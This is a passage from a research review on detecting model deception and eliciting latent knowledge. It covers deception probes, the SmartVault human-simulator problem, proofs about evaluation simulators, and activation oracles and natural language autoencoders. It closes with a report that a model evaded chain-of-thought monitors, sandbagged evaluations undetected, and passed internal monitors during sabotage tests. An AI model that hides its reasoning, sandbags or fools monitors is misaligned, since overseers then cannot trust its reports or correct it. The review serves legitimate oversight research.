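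Even when the styles varied, deception did not correspond to a single direction. One direction gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80, and probes still failed to transfer between domains. Kumar ruled out a mismatch between layers and attributes the transfer failure to how the activations are arranged. He also found no statistically significant set of directions for deception within any one domain, although probes that used five or more dimensions worked consistently. These results don't fit the idea that each kind of deception has its own direction. The information may instead be spread across many weak features, some of which could be surface cues that varying the style did not remove.

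The 2026 paper *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* cites work by Natarajan and others in which different types of deception could have different representations, though some overlapped heavily. Its own experiments compare making things up with leaving things out, and find that success at detecting deception does not always go with success at controlling it. Similarly, Marks and Tegmark found that equally accurate truth probes differed greatly in their effect on answers.

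*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for separate probes aimed at particular kinds of deception. The paper trains its probes by giving Gemma 2 9B the same factual statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The words of the statement can't reveal the label, and the paper concludes that its probes detect intent instead of content. But they could be detecting an instruction to play a dishonest character. The paper then tests the probes on ten sets of deceptive and honest responses, and compares the probe that does best on average with the best probe for each set. Choosing each set's probe from the results on that same set would look better even if the probes differed only by chance.

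*Rift* (2026) presents evidence for a signal of lying that different models share. It collected honest answers and lies about 24 facts from three small models of different designs. Activations from different models are not directly comparable, so it described each one by its similarity to the same 48 reference examples. A probe built on one model could then detect lies in the other two, and the signal also carried over to other formats and languages. Lies about simple facts may therefore have much in common across models. The result is weaker evidence about omissions or misleading truths, which may work differently.

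Surface cues are the best-supported explanation for part of the failure, because Kumar reversed that part by changing the training data. The evidence for separate signals is weaker, because sets of examples that differ in the kind of deception usually also differ in their prompts, subjects and answer length.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

A better test would vary the kind of deception while keeping everything else the same. For example, a chatbot could sell houses and arrange repairs. Before talking to a buyer, it reads an inspection report that mentions termites and decides whether to book a pest controller. That decision is evidence of what it believes about the house. The chatbot has a sales target but no instruction to deceive, so any deception is less likely to be role play.

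Researchers would collect the cases in which it chose to deceive buyers and match each one with an honest case that used the same words:

| Chatbot's reply | Deceptive case | Honest case |
|---|---|---|
| "There are no termites." | The termites are still there | A treatment has killed them |
| "An inspector checked last month." | The inspector found termites | The inspector found none in this house, only next door |
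| A list of faults without the termites | The buyer doesn't know about them | The buyer has already mentioned them |

Both columns mention termites, so neither the reply nor that word in the report would reveal the label. The researchers would then train a probe on the lies in the first row, written in varied styles and about various houses, and test it on the other two rows.

If the probe worked on all three, the earlier failures probably came from surface cues. If it failed on the omissions, researchers would next train a new probe on omissions and test it on other products and styles. If the new probe worked there, that would be good evidence for a separate signal. To check that the model used both signals, researchers could remove the direction for lies and see whether the chatbot stopped lying but still failed to mention the termites.

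Both probes might also fail on new cases. Smith and colleagues point out that a chess program can often play a discovered attack, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, without containing any feature that stands for discovered attacks. Each attack may result only from the program's search for good moves. A model could deceive people in the same way, with each deceptive answer arising from a separate calculation about how to sell the house. "Deception" would then accurately describe what the model does, but the model would contain no common signal for a probe to find.

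## Why does a mismatch make it hard to find out what a model knows?

A second inspector could check a chatbot's claim about whether a house has termites. Models are most useful for questions that people can't check this way, but for those questions, training on human judgements may teach a model to give answers that people find believable, whether or not they are true. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to get honest answers in such cases. *Latent knowledge* is what a model has represented about a situation that its human questioners cannot observe.

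### The guarded diamond

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. It has a camera and many devices for stopping robbers. The devices are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. The core of the system is a *predictor*, a network that takes the camera's recent footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the video the camera will record next. The system runs many sequences through the predictor, scores each predicted video by how good it would look to a person, and carries out the sequence with the best score.

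This approach fails when the search finds a sequence of actions that swaps the diamond for a fake or puts a picture in front of the camera. The predicted video looks perfect, so the sequence gets a high score. The system only has to pick the video that people would like best, so this can happen without any intention to deceive. More cameras would help until the search found a way to fake their footage too.

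According to Christiano and colleagues, the predictor in some sense "knows" about the tampering. Once a screen hides the pedestal, the video no longer depends on what is on the pedestal, so the predictor has to take the screen into account to be accurate. They don't define knowledge formally, but one of their criteria is that some feature of the computation must reliably track the fact, and the predictions must be better because it does. This resembles the definition of a model-native concept in the first section.

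The owner could then avoid bad sequences by asking whether the diamond is still there. To make this possible, the developers add a *reporter*, a second output of the network that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. They train it on cases people understand, such as simple sequences from a weaker system whose attempts at tampering are obvious. They hope it will also answer correctly about sequences that nobody can follow.

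### Two reporters with the same training score

To show how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people training the reporter each describe the world with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities. The human net has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor may instead have a variable for each position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever is at that position.

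A simple function connects the positions to the human values. It goes through the positions until it finds the diamond, then checks which human value fits that position. For example, if the vault covers positions where x and y are between 0 and 5 metres and z is between 0 and 3, a diamond at (2, 2, 1) is inside and one at (40, 3, 1) is outside. A robber's pack can be anywhere, so to tell whether the diamond is in one, the function also has to check what surrounds the diamond.

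A reporter that uses such functions is a *direct translator*. A *human simulator* uses only the footage, the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and reports that. The table shows how each would answer "Where is the diamond?"

| What happens | Diamond in the predictor | Predicted video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | At (2, 2, 1) | Diamond on its pedestal | Inside the vault | Inside the vault |
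| A robber takes it in full view | At (40, 3, 1), inside a pack | Robber leaves with the diamond | In a robber's pack | In a robber's pack |
| A robber puts up a screen first | At (40, 3, 1), inside a pack | Diamond on its pedestal | In a robber's pack | Inside the vault |

The training data contain cases like the first two, because people can label those reliably. Both reporters answer them all correctly, so the data don't favor either one. If training happens to produce the human simulator, the owner is no better off than before, because the reporter will approve any sequence that would fool a person watching the video.

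Labelling errors make training more likely to produce the human simulator. If people label 10,000 cases correctly but label one hidden theft as "inside the vault", the human simulator matches every label and the direct translator matches all but one. Christiano and colleagues think careful labelling could make such errors rare. For example, an AI critic could point out how a person might be wrong, and training could penalise only answers that people are confident are worse than an alternative. They think the bigger obstacle is that the human simulator and the direct translator fit the labels equally well even when every label is right.

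### Can better data break the tie?

The 2021 report presents its search for solutions as a game. A "builder" proposes a method for training the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible situation in which the method would fail. One plausible failure is enough to reject a proposal, because the goal is a method that still works when AI systems are much more capable than people.

The builder could start by collecting harder cases. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the others, and labels what really happened. Suppose people could think of a hundred software flaws in the camera. The operator considers flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer considers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nothing happened. A reporter that simulates this observer gives a wrong answer in training, but one that simulates a more thorough person, who checks all hundred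 flaws, does not. That reporter would still miss an attack based on something people don't know, such as an obscure property of transistors that corrupts the camera's memory.

The builder could then use AI assistants to teach people more about the world, so that operators could carry out and label such attacks too. The breaker replies that training a network to make accurate predictions may be much cheaper than teaching people to understand them. For example, it may cost far less to train a network to predict how proteins fold than to train one that can also explain why they fold that way. For the same budget, the predictor could therefore still use facts that even the best-informed people lacked.

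Finally, the builder could search for the change to the human Bayes net that would let people predict best, and have them adopt it. In the worst case, the best net has no variables for diamonds or robbers. People could use it to predict the video but wouldn't know how to tell from it where the diamond was.

Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code of a program that simulates our universe. The code would predict everything we see, but we would still have to find ourselves in it. They think people might recognise the right correspondence quickly once they found it, because it would suddenly make sense. But they want to explain how people would know it was right, and not just rely on this feeling.

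### When translation is harder than imitation

*Ontology identification* is the problem of finding this correspondence between the model's variables and ours. It matters for honesty as well as understanding, because how hard it is to translate between them affects which reporter is likely to result from training.

Developers could try to select the honest reporter, the direct translator, by favouring simpler reporters. This would work if the predictor has a variable for where the diamond is, because the direct translator only has to find and read that variable, while the human simulator needs a whole model of how people interpret videos. But the direct translator can grow with the gap between the two ontologies, so it could become larger than the human simulator, whose size depends only on how people think.

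Suppose, using invented numbers, that the human simulator takes 10 million bits to describe. The direct translator might take 1,000 bits if the predictor has a variable for the diamond, 100,000 if it uses positions, and 50 million if it uses physical fields, because the translator then has to work up from fields through atoms and molecules to objects. A preference for simplicity could therefore favour the direct translator when the predictor's ontology is close to ours and the human simulator when it is far from ours.

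Christiano and colleagues make the argument more precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and all other cells are dead at the next step. The predictor represents individual cells. People see only how many cells are alive in large blocks of the grid, and explain what they see in terms of a few types of object, such as a group of five live cells that moves diagonally.

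To report whether such an object is present, the direct translator needs its exact pattern of cells, while the human simulator needs only rules for how each type of object behaves. As objects get larger, the descriptions of their patterns would grow in proportion to their size, while the rules would grow more slowly. With objects made of millions of cells, the human simulator could therefore be the simpler of the two, even though every object humans recognise has an exact definition in terms of cells.

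Other ways of favouring the direct translator run into similar problems. The direct translator may be faster, because it can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached, while the human simulator has to infer a person's beliefs from the video. This advantage disappears if those beliefs are easy to infer. Developers could also favour reporters that answer before the predictor has finished computing the video, since the predictor may compute that the diamond is gone before it computes what the camera will show.

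Christiano and colleagues object to this last idea with the example of a robber who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. Once the camera shows a false picture, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the robber will take it. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as it is certain either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so will often answer sooner than an honest one.

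They were more hopeful about combining speed with consistency checks, in which people compare the reporter's answers about nearly identical situations. A reporter that mentions tampering only where people could see it is probably simulating them. But a reporter might learn which checks people can make and give answers that pass them. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 percent.

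It is unclear how often real models need long translations. Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that an AI will describe everyday events in terms of fundamental physics. They also consider an AI that predicts society from principles that don't mention individual people. They worry most about messier mismatches, in which the model's internal computations don't resemble anything people would call a concept. The mismatches in earlier sections, such as "mine or theirs" in Othello and numbers arranged in a circle, all have short translations. But this is weak evidence that most mismatches do, because researchers are much more likely to discover the ones they can translate.

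### When human concepts stop applying

A mismatch is harder to handle when a human concept has no exact counterpart in the model than when it only needs a longer translation. Christiano and colleagues cite several earlier discussions of this problem, including a 2011 paper by Peter de Blanc on *ontological crises*. An agent has an ontological crisis when it replaces the model of the world in which its goals were stated, so that it is no longer clear what they mean.

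For example, scientists once thought that heat was a fluid called caloric, which could move between objects but could not be created. Suppose a robot's goal is to bring as much caloric as possible into a house. The robot then learns that heat is the motion of molecules, and that rubbing two surfaces together produces it. The original goal does not settle whether rubbing the floor counts as bringing in caloric, because the question would not have come up under the old theory.

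In an ontological crisis, an agent changes its own model of the world. The *pointers problem*, which Wentworth described, involves two models, a person's and an AI system's. People care about things in their own model, such as whether a friend is happy, and not just about what they observe. An AI system meant to pursue those things needs something in its model that corresponds to them. If Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is right, it will usually have this.

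The 2021 report avoids part of the difficulty by limiting the questions. In *narrow* elicitation, the reporter only has to be right when the answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening. Suppose an AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, and someone asks whether a chair is the one they sat on a minute ago. Nothing in the AI's model stays the same, but the reporter should still say yes if the chair looks the same because nobody touched it, and no if someone replaced it with an identical one. These are different explanations of why the chair looks the same, and they differ in both the AI's model and the person's.

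The approach becomes less clear when the human concept is wrong. Suppose people believe that bad air, or miasma, causes flu, while the AI's model contains viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and someone asks whether there was miasma. Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say yes if the guests caught flu from each other, because the virus usually produces the pattern that people call miasma. They would like it to say no if someone poisoned the guests. But they don't think the concept is precise enough for a wrong answer to count as a clear failure.

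Narrow elicitation also leaves out dangers that people have no concept for. If tiny machines in someone's brain influenced their choice of a random number, Christiano and colleagues would accept "randomness" as the explanation. They acknowledge that an AI could gradually manipulate people this way, and hope to deal with that separately. One idea is to compare many possible futures that look equally good to people now and distrust a conclusion that people reach in only one of them.

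### What feedback on answers cannot guarantee

The human simulator is a problem even when people and the model share every concept. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove this for a formal version of the problem. They describe the world as a set of variables with causal links between them, and assume that people and the AI agree on what the variables are.

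They call an answer *truthful* if it matches the world, and *honest* if it is the most probable answer according to the agent's own model. In symbols, the answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if

Pr(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what the agent observes)

for every alternative ŷ, where the probabilities come from the agent's model. A forecaster who thinks rain is 70 percent likely and says "rain" is honest even if the day turns out dry. Friedl and colleagues show that under suitable conditions, the two notions coincide for an agent that is capable enough and has enough information. Rewarding true answers therefore seems a sensible way to train honesty.

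But developers can only reward answers that an evaluator believes to be true. In one of the paper's examples, an agent learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. The engineer labels every training example correctly but would miss subtle bugs in harder code. An agent that gives its own best guess and one that predicts the engineer's label both get full marks in training. On the harder code, the first agent reports the bugs it finds, while the second approves any code the engineer would approve. Friedl and colleagues call the second agent an *evaluation simulator*, a more general version of the human simulator.

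They prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, every agent that does as well as possible in training and keeps doing so under changed conditions is an evaluation simulator. They also prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method may still produce an evaluation simulator, unless the method has a way of choosing between equally capable agents. As with the vault, the simulator and the intended agent both get the highest possible reward on every training case, so the reward can't distinguish them.

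The second result shows only that training may produce a dishonest agent. Real training methods are more likely to find some solutions than others that score equally well, and some methods might reliably find the honest one. But the theorem shows that any guarantee of honesty has to come from something besides feedback on answers, such as a known tendency of the training method or information from inside the model. The truth probes in the previous section are an attempt to get that information from inside the model.

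One way to test such methods is to build models that hide what they know. Friedl and colleagues recommend this and cite work by Mallen and others on "quirky" language models, which are trained to answer wrongly in certain marked contexts. Researchers know the right answer, so they can check whether a method recovers it. But if people can answer the questions, the model probably represents the answers in much the same terms as people do. Success would then be evidence that a method can find the right answer when the model gives a wrong one, but not that it could translate an unfamiliar concept into human terms.

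Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address the mismatch. If a question refers to something with no counterpart in the agent's model, their definition does not determine whether the agent is honest, because the agent assigns no probabilities to that thing.

### Would a linear map be enough?

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, address a related problem in which people and a model have different concepts. They ask how to learn people's values from their ratings of an AI's behaviour when the raters misunderstand some of that behaviour, rather than how to get honest answers.

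They assume that a person rates behaviour by adding up the value of each feature the person believes is present. Suppose a programmer gives valid code a value of 2 and a security flaw a value of −5. The programmer rates a valid program with a flaw they don't notice at 2. A developer who takes this rating at face value might conclude that flaws are harmless. If the programmer rates a similar program −3 because they notice its flaw, the difference between the two ratings shows that they value a flaw at −5. The developer can then correct the first program's rating to −3. This works only if the developer knows what the programmer believed about each program and the programmer notices this kind of flaw at least sometimes.

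In practice, nobody has a full list of the features that people use. Lang and Forré therefore propose to use the internal features of a large AI model instead. They show that this can work if some matrix Ψ satisfies two conditions:

Ψ × (model's features of the behaviour) = human features of the behaviour,

Ψ × (model's version of the person's beliefs) = the person's actual beliefs.

Under the first condition, a linear map Ψ translates the model's description into the human one. Under the second, the same map also reproduces people's mistakes. The method only requires that Ψ exists, so nobody has to find it. Developers use the ratings to fit values to the model's version of the person's beliefs, then apply the same values to the model's features of what really happened.

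The method still needs a model of human beliefs, including mistaken ones, much like the human simulator. Here, though, the simulator is useful because the developers know which of the two descriptions is which. Lang and Forré suggest several ways to build it, such as prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator or using an earlier, less capable version of the model. They call this the most speculative part of a preliminary proposal. A prompt might change the model's output without changing its internal features.

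The vault example shows how restrictive the linear condition is. Suppose the predictor has a feature for each position, equal to 1 if the diamond is there and 0 if not. The features for positions inside the vault add up to 1 if the diamond is in the vault and 0 otherwise, so a linear map can translate "inside the vault". But a linear map can't translate "in a robber's pack", even if the predictor also has a feature for the pack at each position, because a weighted sum can't capture whether the diamond and the pack are in the same place. Similarly, a weighted sum couldn't combine "mine or theirs" with whose turn it was to give the colour of an Othello disc. Both concepts have simple nonlinear translations.

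A large model might already have a separate feature for a diamond inside a pack, which would make a linear translation possible. Lang and Forré cite sparse autoencoders as evidence that models represent many human concepts linearly. But the theory requires a map that works for every feature people care about, and the evidence covers only some of those features.

### Why neither problem can wait for the other

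Honest reporting and translation are separate problems. A human simulator fails to report honestly even if translation would be easy, and a reporter asked about miasma may fail to translate even if training has removed every incentive to please people. It is hard to solve one problem before the other, because each gets in the way of solving the other.

Solving translation first would require a way to check whether a proposed translation is right. Researchers could compare its answers with their own on cases they understand, but a human simulator would pass the same test. Solving honesty first would require a way to favour the honest reporter over the human simulator. A preference for simplicity seems to do this when the model's ontology matches ours, but it could favour the human simulator when the ontologies differ.

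Researchers could test whether mismatch has this effect using the Othello network, whose categories are "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. They could train a reporter on the network's activations to say which colour is on each square, with labels from a judge who overlooks diagonal captures. If the training positions came from games with no diagonal captures so far, every label would be correct. They would then test the reporter on similarly early positions that followed a diagonal capture. A direct translator would give the true colour, while a human simulator would give the colour the judge expected.

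A repeat of the experiment could use questions and labels in terms of "mine" and "theirs", which match the network's own categories. If reporters copied the judge's mistakes more often when they had to answer in terms of "black" and "white", that would be evidence that mismatch makes dishonest reporting more likely.

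## Can people learn or name the concepts a model has and they lack?

If some of a model's concepts can't be translated at all, even a perfectly honest reporter couldn't fully convey what the model represents, because it would have to use human words.

### Could a concept be beyond translation?

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that we could never have good reason to think someone's concepts were radically different from ours. He identified a conceptual scheme with a set of languages that people can translate into one another, so two speakers would have different schemes only if nobody could translate between their languages.

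Davidson first considered a language that we can't translate at all. To treat a stranger's noises as speech, we have to credit the stranger with detailed beliefs and intentions, and he thought we could hardly do this without translating the words. An interpreter wouldn't help. If we understood Saturnian, and someone told us in Saturnian that they could translate Plutonian, which we can't, we would have to ask whether we had understood them correctly.

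Davidson also argued that we cannot make sense of a different conceptual scheme whose sentences are mostly true but untranslatable, because we have no idea of truth in a language that is independent of translation. For example, an English speaker would explain when the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true by saying that it is true if snow is white, which is already a translation.

Davidson then turned to partial failures of translation. Suppose a friend sees a ketch and calls it a yawl, which is a different type of sailing boat. The friend may have misjudged the boat or may use the word "yawl" differently. He argued that we can interpret people only by assuming that they are right about most things, and that where a disagreement remains, no general principle decides whether their beliefs or their concepts differ from ours. KataGo raises the same question when it treats a doomed ring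 of stones as safe. It may have an unusual concept of a living group, or the usual concept and a false belief about rings.

*In defence of a Dogma* (2004) disputes Davidson's conclusion, arguing that his reasoning depends on an equivocation and that alternative conceptual schemes could exist even if no language is untranslatable. But the practical problem remains even if Davidson is right, for three reasons.

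First, he rejects only radical differences. He accepts that one language may have a simple term with no match in another, as long as the two share enough for us to understand the gap. A model's concepts could be like this, so even if we could translate 99 percent of them, the rest might include the one on which an action's safety depends.

A network is also not a speaker. Even without translating AlphaZero's activations, we know they do something useful because the program wins games. Researchers can also change the activations and see whether the moves change, which gives them evidence of a concept before they have words for it.

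A concept can be translatable but too complicated for anyone to use. Suppose a model classifies a scan as cancerous when a weighted sum of 5,000 measurements passes a threshold. Someone could write this rule in English, but a doctor could only run the calculation, not learn to see the pattern or notice when it had stopped making sense.

### Teaching by example

The main advantage of teaching by example is that the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves did not need a definition of the ideas behind them. Hewitt and colleagues explain the choice of such strong players with the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's theory that people can learn things just beyond what they can do alone. A beginner would probably have learned nothing from the same examples.

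The learner's ability also matters when the learner is a model. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models kinds of answer, such as short or flattering ones, by putting ten examples in the prompt. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did quite well, but the much smaller Gemma 3 4B did far worse.

Any set of examples fits more than one concept, as with the grandmasters' puzzles, and a teacher who can't state the concept can't correct a misunderstanding directly. Without an independent standard, such as the result of a chess game, the teacher also can't tell whether the model's concept is worth learning.

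### Inventing words

Even people who have learned a concept need some way to refer to it. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description might capture any concept, but they compare this to describing a house whenever you want to mention one. A word is shorter and combines with others, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse". They want new words because a familiar one encourages people to assume that the model's concept matches their own.

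A language model starts by turning each word into a list of numbers, called its embedding. Their method adds an embedding for a new word, uses the word in requests such as "Give me a ___ answer", and adjusts that embedding until the model gives the desired kind of answer. The rest of the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

In one experiment, researchers took a concept from a Gemma model itself. The model scored its own answers to many questions, and the researchers trained a new word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. When they used the word to ask for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, the model scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for answers that were "extremely not" good. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was bad in this sense, the model refused to give one. The refusal helped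 the researchers understand the model's standard, because refusals were often its lowest-scoring answers. The 0.6 difference is modest, partly because the model gave most answers a 4.

The follow-up with Tafjord asked whether a model could define its new words. The researchers trained words for seven kinds of answer, then asked Gemma 3 4B for synonyms and gave it a twelve-question questionnaire about each word. Gemini turned the questionnaire answers into a single description. To test a description, the researchers put it into the request in place of the new word and calculated

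(ordinary score − score with the description) / (ordinary score − score of the training examples).

For instance, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for the word meaning "one sentence long" averaged 1.2. A description that brought the average down to 7 sentences would close 35.9 of the 41.7-sentence gap, for a score of 86 percent. The table shows results for four of the words and the average for all seven.

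| Kind of answer | New word | Full description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence long | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Uses "like" often | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

A description can score high and still be wrong. The description for wrong answers told the model to reply with random words or strings of characters, cut its answers short and sometimes refuse to engage. This made the answers even worse than the training examples, so the description scored 127 percent. But someone who read it would not learn that the word meant "incorrect", which also covers a fluent, confident answer with the wrong date.

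Sometimes the model's synonym works on models but makes no sense to people. Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the one-sentence word. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call "lack" a *machine-only synonym*. The result is informal and comes from two Google models, but it shows that an English word can affect models in a way that its dictionary meaning doesn't predict.

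People had chosen these seven concepts, so the researchers already knew what a correct definition would be. They also trained a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to its usual ones, a property people can't easily describe. Gemma produced such answers 67 percent of the time with the new word, compared with 28 percent when it saw five examples instead. The test measured only whether the word controlled the answers, and a person can use such a word without knowing what makes an answer probable.

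### Turning activations into sentences

Another approach trains a model to describe activations in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called oracles, to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In one test, the other model played a game in which it had to help the user guess a secret word, such as "tree", without saying it. The oracle identified both the model's goal and the word. Oracles trained on more varied tasks did better, including on activations very different from those in training.

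It's hard to tell how much an activation oracle learns about another model's processing. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle could use the model's activations to reconstruct the text the model was reading, then answer from that text. Its answers might be correct, but they would come from the oracle's own understanding of the text rather than from how the model represented it.

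Oracles also need training questions with known answers. Natural language autoencoders avoid this by checking whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to turn activations h into text, and another to turn the text back into activations ĥ. They measured success by

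1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.5 and the rebuilt activations an error of 0.15, the score is 0.7. Their systems for three Claude models, made by Anthropic, scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language, and the descriptions suggested that it had come to treat the user as a native speaker of that language. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

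The researchers also tested a description by editing it. When Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description at the end of the first line mentioned a rhyme on "rabbit". They changed the rabbit to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model along the difference. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". The descriptions usually got the general subject right, but they also contained false details, such as naming a king the text didn't mention.

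### What a model can put into words

These methods leave open how much a model could itself report of what it represents. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Claude models, uses word directions like those that matched between vision and language models. Each direction makes the model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The "soccer" direction was strongly active just before the model answered "Soccer", and when they replaced it with the "rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby".

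Researchers took a model's full representation of a concept from its activations when it was asked to talk about that concept. They split the representation into a part made from a few word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for 6 to 7 percent of the variation. Swapping it for another concept's word part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers 59 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the remainder. A small part of the representation therefore has much more influence than the rest on what the model reports.

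The other 93 percent of the representation of soccer isn't necessarily made up of concepts we lack. It could be about how the game is played or which words tend to appear near it. But one experiment does show a model using a distinction without activating the direction for its name. When Claude had to predict the next word of a story in the past tense, it chose a suitable word, but "past" was not among the active word directions. When the researchers asked when the story took place, "past" became active as Claude read the same text.

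The method can find only concepts that have a word, and in its basic form that word must be a single token, the unit of text the model processes. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends this kind of reading to longer phrases, which it scores against the activations. A concept with no word or phrase could at best appear as a mixture of several familiar ones.

### The nearest familiar concept

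With all these methods, a translator that has learned only from human descriptions may describe an unfamiliar concept as the most similar familiar one. Natural language autoencoders are especially prone to this because their training starts from summaries of ordinary text written by Claude. The rebuilding test doesn't require readable text, so training also penalises descriptions that stray too far from this starting style. A weaker penalty would leave more room for unfamiliar concepts, but the two networks could then develop a private code that uses English words in ways people don't, as Gemma does with "lack".

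Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that rebuilding activations from a description tests whether the description picks out the right internal state, not whether its claims about that state are true. Suppose a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and that the state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to rebuild the activations, in which case the second could be false without lowering the reconstruction score.

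According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions from Slava Chalnev's independent version of the method identified the right activations among 1,000 candidates 95.7 percent of the time. But simple linear probes classified the same activations better, so the descriptions had left out or obscured information that a probe could read.

People can't solve this by rejecting descriptions that sound strange. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives the example of a description that mentions dogs when the text is a recipe. The description is probably wrong, but it might correctly describe the computation, so the paper doesn't call it false. For a model-native concept, a strange description might be better than a familiar one.

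One way to check a description of a model's concept is to predict new cases from the description alone. Take the camera software from the first section, which focuses in the same way on dogs, toddlers and dropped keys. Suppose its category is active on 60 dogs, 30 toddlers and 10 sets of keys, and a translator calls it "pets and small children". That description fits 90 of the 100 photographs, but it wrongly predicts that the category will be active for a dog photographed at eye level on a hillside and inactive for a glove on the floor. Testing the description on more photographs like the first hundred would miss both mistakes.

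Šekrst and Geld describe a similar weakness in an established test of labels for a network's features, which measures how well a label predicts when the feature is active. The test can't distinguish a correct label from one that is merely correlated with the feature. The test cases should therefore be ones where plausible descriptions disagree. Someone who doesn't yet know the right description can start with the exceptions, such as the keys, and look for more cases like them. A person should make the predictions, since another model might understand a private code.

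Researchers can also test a description by changing the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. Šekrst and Geld cite work on a Claude model that had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced a feature labelled "Texas" with one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If the label had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed to Sacramento.

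But even after a successful intervention, two descriptions can still fit the evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their descriptions more often mention a belief that the model is being tested when the conversation is a test than when it is real, and do so less often when the tests are made more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing how artificial the prompt looks would change in the same way. To tell which description is right, researchers could use real requests that look artificial, such as a student pasting in a textbook exercise, and realistic requests that contain a clear clue that they are tests. A signal for artificiality should be stronger on the first kind, and a belief about being tested should be stronger on the second.

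Other tests use models that hide information researchers already know. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) decoded the differences between models trained to hide a word and their original versions, and recovered the word for most of the models. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) looks for facts that a model doesn't state when asked, such as a writer's native language. To check whether the decoded descriptions reveal more than the text does, it asks the model for each fact in 32 ways, given either the text or the descriptions. But as with the "quirky" models that hide known answers, success on these tests involves only human concepts.

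### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. People can read it directly, so it is an attractive way to monitor what a model is doing. But Šekrst and Geld summarise studies in which models often gave the same answer after researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted errors. In other studies, models followed a biased hint in the question without mentioning it. The written steps therefore did not always produce the answer.

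Chains of thought can still be useful evidence. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* describes a 2025 paper, co-written by several OpenAI researchers, that called monitoring them valuable but "fragile". A written plan to cheat is strong grounds for suspicion, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence that the model has no such plan.

This kind of monitoring seems to be getting harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with GPT-6 Astra in September, states that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. The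 Stack, a technology news site, quotes Astra's system card as reporting lower monitorability at most output lengths.

Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to hide what it was doing. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. The results therefore show that Astra can evade monitoring, not that it usually tries to. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit models that don't depend on the chain of thought.

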